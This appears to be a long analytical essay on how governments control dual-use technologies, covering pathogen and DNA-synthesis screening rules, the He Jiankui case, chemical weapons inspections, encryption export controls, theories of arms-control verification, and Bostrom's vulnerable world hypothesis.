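In 1995 a white supremacist in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail order from a commercial collection for about $240. Congress responded with a law regulating transfers of listed pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the controls to possession. Any American laboratory that wants to hold one of several dozen "select agents" must now register, whatever its source of funding, and the FBI checks the staff who will have access. These rules make it harder for outsiders to get a dangerous strain, something Aum Shinrikyo never managed to obtain. They help less against insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

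Forty-two countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group. The group formed in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients bought from Western companies. Its lists cover pathogens, toxins and equipment such as large fermenters. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has no legal power over its members, who each decide which sales to allow.

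Control lists work less well for pathogens than for nuclear material. Someone who cannot buy a listed bacterium may be able to find it in soil or a sick animal, though picking out a dangerous strain takes skill. Lists can also cover only known organisms. In addition, laboratories can now build some viruses from a published sequence without a sample.

### Rules that come with the money

Laboratory accidents can kill people. In 1978 a photographer at Birmingham's medical school became the last person to die of smallpox, which had almost certainly escaped from a laboratory in the same building. British safety law now applies to every laboratory that genetically modifies microbes, whoever pays for the work.

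American biosafety rules mostly apply to institutions that take federal money. NIH still requires its grant recipients to follow the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, and these cover only research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. A university bound by them must have a biosafety committee and report significant accidents. In August NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified human pathogens, while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Institutions would have to report every incident at the two highest of the four levels of laboratory containment (NIH's comparison of the old and new rules, 2026). The new rules would still not apply to a company that takes no NIH money.

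Agencies can introduce grant conditions quickly because they don't have to wait for Congress, and universities can rarely afford to refuse. The next administration can also change the conditions easily. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new properties such as the ability to spread more easily. The order also called for new policies on risky research and on DNA synthesis.

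The research policy, published in July 2026, replaced the older rules on "dual use research of concern". It appears to cover all pathogens, whereas the earlier rules focused on listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic. Federal agencies may no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including any that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. They also may not fund the revival of extinct pathogens, so the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus would now be ineligible. Another banned category is "mirror life", meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. If it is unclear whether a project is banned, a new board outside the funding agency will review it. Offenders can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

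The policy divided even scientists who wanted tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for them, told *Science* that the policy's vague wording could make it too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers run experiments to learn what will happen and cannot always predict the results. Both worried that uncertainty would deter researchers from nearly harmless work. Some evidence already supports this concern. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Those projects are still on hold.

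Privately funded research is the larger gap. Institutions have to report such experiments, but the funding ban does not cover the work. A government working group will consider whether to regulate it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would probably need a new law. Until then, a sponsor that doesn't need federal grants can pay for an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund.

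### He Jiankui and the edited children

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He had trained in the United States, at Rice University and Stanford, before joining the Southern University of Science and Technology. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Any change would pass to the girls' children.

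The editing met no medical need. Clinics could already stop a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, and He's team also did this. The results were also poor. By He's own data, one twin kept a working copy of the gene, and neither had the natural variant known to protect people. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

Before He Jiankui's experiment, China's health ministry had already forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, though the 2003 rule carried no criminal penalty of its own. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called heritable editing irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. The US National Academies were more permissive in a 2017 report, which accepted that trials might one day be justified for serious diseases if no reasonable alternative existed. He Jiankui cited the report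 in his defence, although his experiment plainly did not meet those conditions.

Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans. Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut of Stanford said they had tried to talk him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies for months. Michael Deem, his doctoral supervisor at Rice, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some of the volunteers gave consent. Deem's lawyers later denied that he had taken part in research on people. Stanford investigated Porteus, Hurlbut and a third scientist, Stephen Quake, and found no misconduct.

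None of them raised a public alarm. Some thought they had changed his mind or felt bound by confidentiality, and there was no obvious body to tell. The story came out only when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the trial's entry in a Chinese registry. Three days later, He defended the work before a mostly hostile audience at a summit in Hong Kong.

His university dismissed him. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, whose HIV would have barred them from fertility treatment under Chinese rules. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The authorities also banned him for life from reproductive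 medicine. China then made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Professional norms led almost every scientist who commented to condemn the experiment, but only after the births. At the time of Asilomar, anyone who ignored the agreed limits would have needed materials and goodwill from the other scientists. By 2018 the editing components were cheap and easy to buy, so He could ignore the objections of foreign colleagues as long as he had embryologists and a clinic. He also seems to have expected fame. The need for a clinic supports medical licensing, because a government knows where a licensed clinic is and can revoke its licence.

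### Why scientists disagreed about a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing in *Nature*. They wanted governments to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plans internationally and found broad support at home. Research on embryos that nobody meant to implant could continue.

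The signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Paul Berg. Jennifer Doudna, who had developed CRISPR with Charpentier, did not sign, and David Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar with Berg, also opposed the moratorium. Hardly anyone on either side thought the technique was ready to use. Supporters believed that general statements about caution had failed, because He Jiankui had been able to read them as permission, and that only governments could make a clear commitment. Opponents preferred strict regulation that could change with the evidence. They worried that a moratorium would be hard to lift and impossible to enforce against a scientist working in secret.

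The supporters had the stronger argument about clarity, since He Jiankui had exploited a conditional standard, but their opponents were right about enforcement, because China's ban had not stopped him. A criminal penalty that doctors and embryologists would know about, which China adopted, was probably the more useful remedy, though it works only country by country. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing and that none expressly allowed it, but many countries had no policy at all.

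Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. The same year an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

### Screening DNA orders

Controls on embryo editing depend on clinics. Screening for synthetic DNA is meant to make suppliers a choke point without restricting ordinary research.

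When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA. If either check raises a concern, trained staff ask the customer for an explanation, and they can refuse the order or report it to the authorities. Many flagged orders are legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and tests need DNA from dangerous organisms, so the follow-up needs human judgement. DNA is now so cheap that an hour of expert review can easily cost more than the company earns from the order.

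Companies began screening before any government required it. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Responsible firms had reputations to protect, and a disaster traced to one supplier would have hurt them all. But a firm that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster.

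High screening coverage also gives less protection when attackers can choose their supplier. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that they recognise a dangerous one nine times out of ten. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72 per cent chance of failing (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knows which suppliers do not screen can order from one of them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are that more than 80 per cent of companies screen both orders and customers and that outsiders cannot tell which companies might let an order through. A law that covered every supplier would protect better than secrecy, at least in the countries that adopted it.

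Software that looks for similarity to known threats may also miss some sequences designed with AI. This is one reason for the work on marking such designs that NTI describes in *Innovation Enables Responsibility*.

### The American policy of November 2026

For years the American government only recommended screening. In April 2024 a new framework required recipients of federal life-science grants to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but Trump's executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement was due within three months but took eighteen. In the meantime, a group of scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for compulsory screening.

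The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone who spends federal life-sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

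Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities will have good reason to police their own purchasing. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market, and major American suppliers have endorsed such legislation. These suppliers already pay for screening, so a law would mainly burden their cheaper rivals, much as limits on CFCs benefited DuPont.

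Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a start but thinks the 50-letter threshold leaves a gap, Wang Fang (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Gronvall noted that there are many ways to modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

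### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company sees each order. For now the machines mostly produce short pieces, which users have to join together, and many need chemicals from the manufacturer. A government can therefore still regulate the machines through the firms that make and supply them.

The new American policy tries to build screening into the synthesiser itself. Grant recipients may buy only synthesisers that will not run a job until an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline work. Like EPA's rule on fuel inlets for cars, the requirement applies only to new equipment, so it leaves out the many synthesisers that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not oblige them to. Old synthesisers will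 eventually wear out, but an attacker could avoid screening with a single one that still works.

### Britain, the European Union and China

In screening guidance published in October 2024, Britain asked suppliers to check sequences and customers, and buyers to choose suppliers that do so, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory for companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the EU. The European Parliament and member governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

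China's broad Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, and bars individuals from owning them. The law does not itself require DNA suppliers to screen orders, but some large Chinese suppliers do so as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

DNA is easy to post, so a country gains less from strict rules if other countries are lax. A treaty could solve this, but the talks in Geneva give little reason to expect one soon. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks trade would work faster, since foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. The Montreal Protocol also used access to markets to influence countries that had not joined. The November policy puts weaker pressure on foreign suppliers, because they can give up federally funded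 customers and still sell to everyone else in the United States.

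## Other explanations of why some technologies are controlled

International inspectors check nuclear material in almost every country that has any, but nobody inspects laboratories for biological weapons. Concentration is only one possible reason for this difference, because the two technologies differ in many other ways. A better test is to look at technologies for which the rival explanations make different predictions.

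### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that an arms control agreement has to give each government enough information to catch the others cheating, without revealing secrets unrelated to the agreement to foreign inspectors.

How much information a government needs depends on distinguishability, or how easily it can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so a government can usually tell from spies or satellite images which one a shipyard is building. Many military drones look just like civilian ones, so someone may have to go inside the factory to find out which kind it makes. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian versions follow the same path of development,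 how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon.

The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection could reveal. Vaynman and Volpe's measure of integration combines the range of a technology's uses with the cost of each additional unit. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones could also learn about unarmed military drones and about power systems that competitors would like to copy. A visit to a power reactor reveals very little about tanks or fighter aircraft.

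| | Little integrated | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, because inspectors are hardly needed and would learn little. Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites before 1970 | Modest prospects. Governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go. Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. Agreements need intrusive inspections, but governments can tolerate them. Nuclear technology; chemical weapons; biotechnology before 1953 | A "dead zone", where inspections are both necessary and unacceptable. Biotechnology since 1953; satellites since 1970; recent drones; cyber weapons |

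To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and scored each as high or low on each of the two dimensions. Five of the technologies changed so much over time that they count twice, which makes 29 cases. For each case, Vaynman and Volpe examined the agreements that governments reached and the negotiations that failed. Sixteen of the cases are widely integrated technologies that are easy to distinguish, and only two belong to the category with the best prospects.

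Vaynman and Volpe consider civilian and military uses of nuclear technology hard to distinguish. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a civilian programme can look like a weapons programme until quite late. American intelligence warned in 1963 that the early stages of making plutonium for weapons were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". An agreement therefore needed inspectors inside the plants. They argue that governments accepted the inspectors because nuclear technology is little integrated. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

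Vaynman and Volpe classify biotechnology as a niche technology until 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and put it in a different category after that. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which an enemy would notice, but did not ban possession. After 1953, biology spread through medicine, farming and industry. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned possession but did not provide for inspectors.

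The evidence from biology is weaker than it looks. Drug companies were already growing microbes on a large scale to make penicillin in the 1940s, and genetic engineering began only in the 1970s, so 1953 is a rather arbitrary boundary. The theory also predicts that agreements in the dead zone will fail, and Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention in its favour because the treaty is so hard to verify. That is reasonable, but then neither a missing treaty nor a weak one would count against the theory.

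### Missiles and satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union owned most of the world's long-range missiles and satellites throughout the Cold War. If concentration were enough to make control possible, the difficulty of reaching agreement should have stayed about the same.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become more different. Armies kept missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed agreements limiting missiles in 1972 and 1979.

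Other scholars credit better spy satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence attributed the improvement to differences between the rockets in a 1971 estimate. Both probably helped, since the differences were useful only if satellites could detect them.

Satellites became harder to control over time. Early ones did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident they could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. From the 1970s, spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Armed forces had also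 come to depend on satellites, so inspections would have exposed much more than before. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Some of this evidence is what governments said about their own motives, which may not be the whole truth. A government that doesn't want an agreement can always say that the other side might cheat. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, but it was also developing such a weapon, which it tested against a satellite the following year.

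Even so, these cases count against the simplest version of the concentration argument. Two owners could not agree on satellites, and they agreed on missiles only after these had become easier to recognise. But both negotiations were about limiting the owners' own weapons. Concentration helps more when the owners want to keep a capability from everyone else. In 1968, four years after the missile talks failed, the same two governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricted other countries.

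Vaynman and Volpe's theory also overlaps with the cost-based explanation it might replace. Their measure of integration includes cost, so expensive technologies tend to score as less integrated. Nuclear technology is both expensive and specialised, so nuclear inspections are consistent with either explanation.

### Inspecting a widespread industry

Chemical technology is diffuse. Companies operate thousands of chemical plants and supply almost every other industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, nevertheless has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This suggests that inspections can work for technologies that are not concentrated.

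The chemical treaty, like the biological one, defines a weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical can count as one. It also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine how closely the OPCW monitors them. The descriptions below follow the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) and include a fourth group for unlisted chemicals.

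| Group | What it contains | When a plant must declare production |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | Almost always; no country may hold more than one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that could help make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large quantities | Above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
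| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that could help make weapons but that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products of plants that might be able to switch to weapons work | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Governments collect the figures from companies and report them every year. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates this duty. Britain, for example, submitted its 2024 declaration in March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. Inspectors then visit some plants to check the declarations. The treaty sets a higher threshold for most inspections than for declarations. A Schedule 3 plant is open to inspection only if it makes more than 200 tonnes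 a year.

Under a procedure called managed access, the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Staff may put away documents, cover equipment and log off computers. In a sensitive building, they may let inspectors see only a few rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only whether a listed chemical is present, which keeps a company's recipes private. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. Some governments wanted more protection. American law, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples abroad.

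By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It had also confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that members had declared. The last of these, which were American, were destroyed in July 2023. All 97 declared weapons factories had been destroyed or converted to peaceful use.

The total makes these inspections seem more frequent than they are. The OPCW now plans about 200 a year, and several thousand plants making unlisted chemicals are open to inspection, so inspectors are likely to visit most of them only once in a few decades. Random visits to American biological sites might have been not much less frequent, and Donald Mahley used that low rate as an argument against inspecting them. But quantity thresholds let chemical inspectors concentrate on the plants that matter most, because an army needs tonnes of a chemical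 weapon and chemicals do not multiply. The size of a biological laboratory is a poor guide to its danger, since a few bacteria can grow into a large stock.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the Chemical Weapons Convention to the minor role of chemical weapons in armed forces, which means that inspectors learn little about a country's other weapons. The chemical industry had more to lose from inspections, and companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The Montreal Protocol used the same incentive. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Convention.

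### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it could never confirm that Syria had declared everything. It also documented many later chemical attacks and attributed several to the Syrian armed forces. Some of these attacks used chlorine, which isn't listed in the convention's schedules because too many industries need it.

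*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected its ally in the UN Security Council. Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. They visited eight undeclared locations in late 2025 and early 2026 and found more evidence that the old government had withheld information (OPCW, 2026). Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared stock.

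The Chemical Weapons Convention's most powerful instrument is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop it. No government has ever demanded one, even in Syria. Governments may fear that finding nothing would clear the suspect, or that the suspect would demand an inspection in return.

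Wasil and colleagues conclude from the chemical, nuclear and biological treaties that effective agreements need strong verification. Syria's record supports a more limited claim. Inspectors removed most of a large arsenal and gathered evidence that the government was lying, but they could not make it stop. Even a technology that is easy enough to inspect can be hard to control if a powerful country protects the offender.

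### Encryption, which has no material to control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It needs a computer, but the method is pure information. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how the American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading.

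Publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s. It lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key, which made encryption practical for business. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that a conference on cryptography might violate arms export law. After a public dispute, the agency began talking openly to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited national security review of research.

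The government continued to classify strong encryption products as munitions, so companies needed permission to export them. Much of the software they could freely sell abroad in the 1990s used keys of only 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys, which allow about 300 trillion trillion times as many combinations.

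Anyone determined to get strong encryption could get it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Supporters later printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. Courts began to treat code as speech. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption where their governments allowed it. Thirty-three countries coordinated their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, but each decided for itself how to apply them.

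In 1996 a National Research Council report concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and the government dropped most of the controls within a few years. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, while costing American companies sales and damaging trust in the NSA. They also weakened security at home, because programmers never removed the old export-grade encryption from many websites, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick those sites into using it.

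Whether the policy failed depends on its purpose. It could not keep strong encryption from a determined spy or criminal, but it may have kept much ordinary foreign traffic readable for longer. Controlling the companies that sold software to millions of people could restrict only those customers who used whatever encryption came with the product.

### Agreement about danger

Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and judges that all four except the internet pose a risk to safety or security. Barriers to entry are high for nuclear technology, were high at first for the internet, and are low for encryption and genetic engineering. Encryption is the only one without physical assets that a government could control. Vermeer therefore thinks control is easier when there is something physical to focus on, but also puts great weight on whether the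 people involved agree about the danger.

Encryption fits this view. Control worked best soon after the NSA persuaded academics that its concern was legitimate, and broke down as companies and officials came to want different things. The moratorium before the Asilomar conference also held while biologists agreed about the risks. There was no comparable agreement about what AI might do in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

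Both successes have another explanation, however. Vermeer rates the barriers to genetic engineering as low, but only a few laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1974. The number of encryption users grew as agreement faded, and this growth probably helped cause the disagreement. Banks and online shops need encryption to protect their customers, so they saw more benefit in it than the NSA did.

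Governments can also agree that a technology is dangerous without agreeing on what to do about it. Nearly all of them condemn biological weapons, but in half a century they have not agreed on inspections. Even the danger of the nuclear bomb was disputed at first. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research on the bomb's history, says that people at the time disagreed about whether it threatened humanity as a whole. Scholars can easily overestimate how much agreement there was before a successful treaty, because the treaty itself seems to prove it.

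### Too early or too late

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, the political scientist Florian Rabitz (2025) argues that concentration makes agreement harder when a technology is new. The few countries that have the technology receive most of the benefits and want light rules, while the others worry about the risks or want a share. Nobody yet knows how large the risks and benefits will be, which gives governments more to disagree about.

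Both problems ease as the technology spreads and people learn more about it, but by then companies, laws and habits have formed around it, which Rabitz calls lock-in. Governments find it easier to turn existing guidelines into law than to write different rules. This is an international version of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980, in which a technology is easy to change early on but has become hard to change by the time people understand its effects.

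Rabitz's example of a young technology is synthetic biology. The United States, China and a few other industrialised countries do most of the research. Poorer countries ask for access to the technology or protection from its risks, and the United States has resisted international rules that would burden its companies. So far governments have produced mostly non-binding guidance.

The example of an old technology is nuclear power, where reactor safety has separate treaties from weapons. Governments issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed two conventions on warnings and help after an accident, but not on preventing one. A 1994 convention made the older safety principles binding, with only weak rules on reporting and compliance. Even the worst accident in the industry's history changed the legal force of the rules much more than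 their content.

Reactor safety is good evidence that rules tend to persist, but it does not show that lock-in was the reason. Governments may have been unwilling to let foreigners decide whether a reactor was safe enough to run. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits Rabitz's argument poorly, because governments negotiated it when the chemical industry was more than a century old, and it went far beyond the Geneva Protocol's ban on use.

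The NPT is another exception, because it imposed strict obligations when few countries had nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers accepted it because most of those obligations fell on other countries. They have resisted disarmament, as Rabitz would expect. Concentration can therefore help or hinder control, depending largely on whether a rule restricts the countries that already have the technology.

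### Which explanation fits which case

None of these explanations accounts for every case. In the table, "unclear" means that an explanation makes no firm prediction or that the evidence is too mixed to judge.

| Case | Concentration | Distinguishability and integration | Agreement about danger | Timing and lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections under the NPT | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
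| No inspections for biological weapons | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear |
| Inspections of the chemical industry | Does not fit | Mostly fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Missile talks fail in 1964, succeed in the 1970s | Does not fit | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anti-satellite talks fail | Does not fit | Fits | Unclear | Partly fits |
| End of encryption controls | Fits | Outside the data | Fits | Fits |
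| Reactor safety rules change little | Unclear | Outside the data | Does not fit | Fits |

Vaynman and Volpe's theory works best on the question it was designed to answer, whether governments can verify an agreement. It is the only one of the four that explains why the same two countries succeeded with missiles and failed with satellites. Concentration is more useful for predicting whether suppliers can deny a technology to others, which does not require inspections in the buyer's country. It explains the end of encryption controls well, because users could copy the product and no longer depended on a supplier. Agreement and timing help explain when governments act and how far they go, but both are harder to measure before the outcome is known.

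Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military AI will look much like civilian AI and both will have a great many uses. But their evidence has little bearing on the chips that AI needs, because they left out components such as microprocessors, along with support technologies such as cryptography. They did so because these are not weapons in themselves and governments have less reason to negotiate limits on them. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, since most are widely used, have military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart, and are not subject to any international arms limits.

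Components do, however, strongly affect who can get a technology. Governments that control the supply of a component can restrict it without a treaty or inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, the stricter predecessor of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The members had to agree with one another but did not need Soviet consent.

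## Does wide access to dangerous technology require surveillance?

Controls on components and suppliers work only while users depend on those components and suppliers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, considers a weapon of mass destruction that people could make without anything a government could withhold. He argues that civilisation might survive such an invention only with far more policing and far stronger global institutions than it has now.

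### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop their research, he would have had to tell them why, and sooner or later someone else would have made the same discovery. The government could have closed physics departments, but some of the displaced physicists would have guessed the reason. It could have banned glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities, and that governments would have resorted to police raids, paid informers and on-the-spot executions.

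Bostrom considers it lucky that nuclear bombs need fissile material. Nobody in 1933 could have known that releasing nuclear energy would take an industrial programme. The energy itself is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball.

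More precisely, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

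A black ball need not be a cheap weapon. It could also be a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, an everyday activity whose small harms add up to a disaster, or an experiment that goes wrong. For cheap weapons, the argument has six steps:

1. Technology may one day let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with materials that are available everywhere.
2. If enough people can do this, some of them will, because hardly any act is so cruel or self-defeating that nobody would choose it.
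3. Secrecy, controls on materials, threats of punishment and attempts to change people's minds would not prevent enough of the attacks.
4. The police would therefore have to stop attackers while they were still preparing, which means watching everybody.
5. An attack from one badly policed country could harm all the others, so a global authority would have to make every state take part.
6. The warning might come only days or hours ahead, so governments would need to have built the system already.

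Bostrom illustrates the fourth step with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious activity, and officers would watch whatever it flagged. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

He does not say that governments should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If the hypothesis is likely to be true, that is a strong reason for surveillance and global governance, but he does not weigh that reason against the opposing ones.

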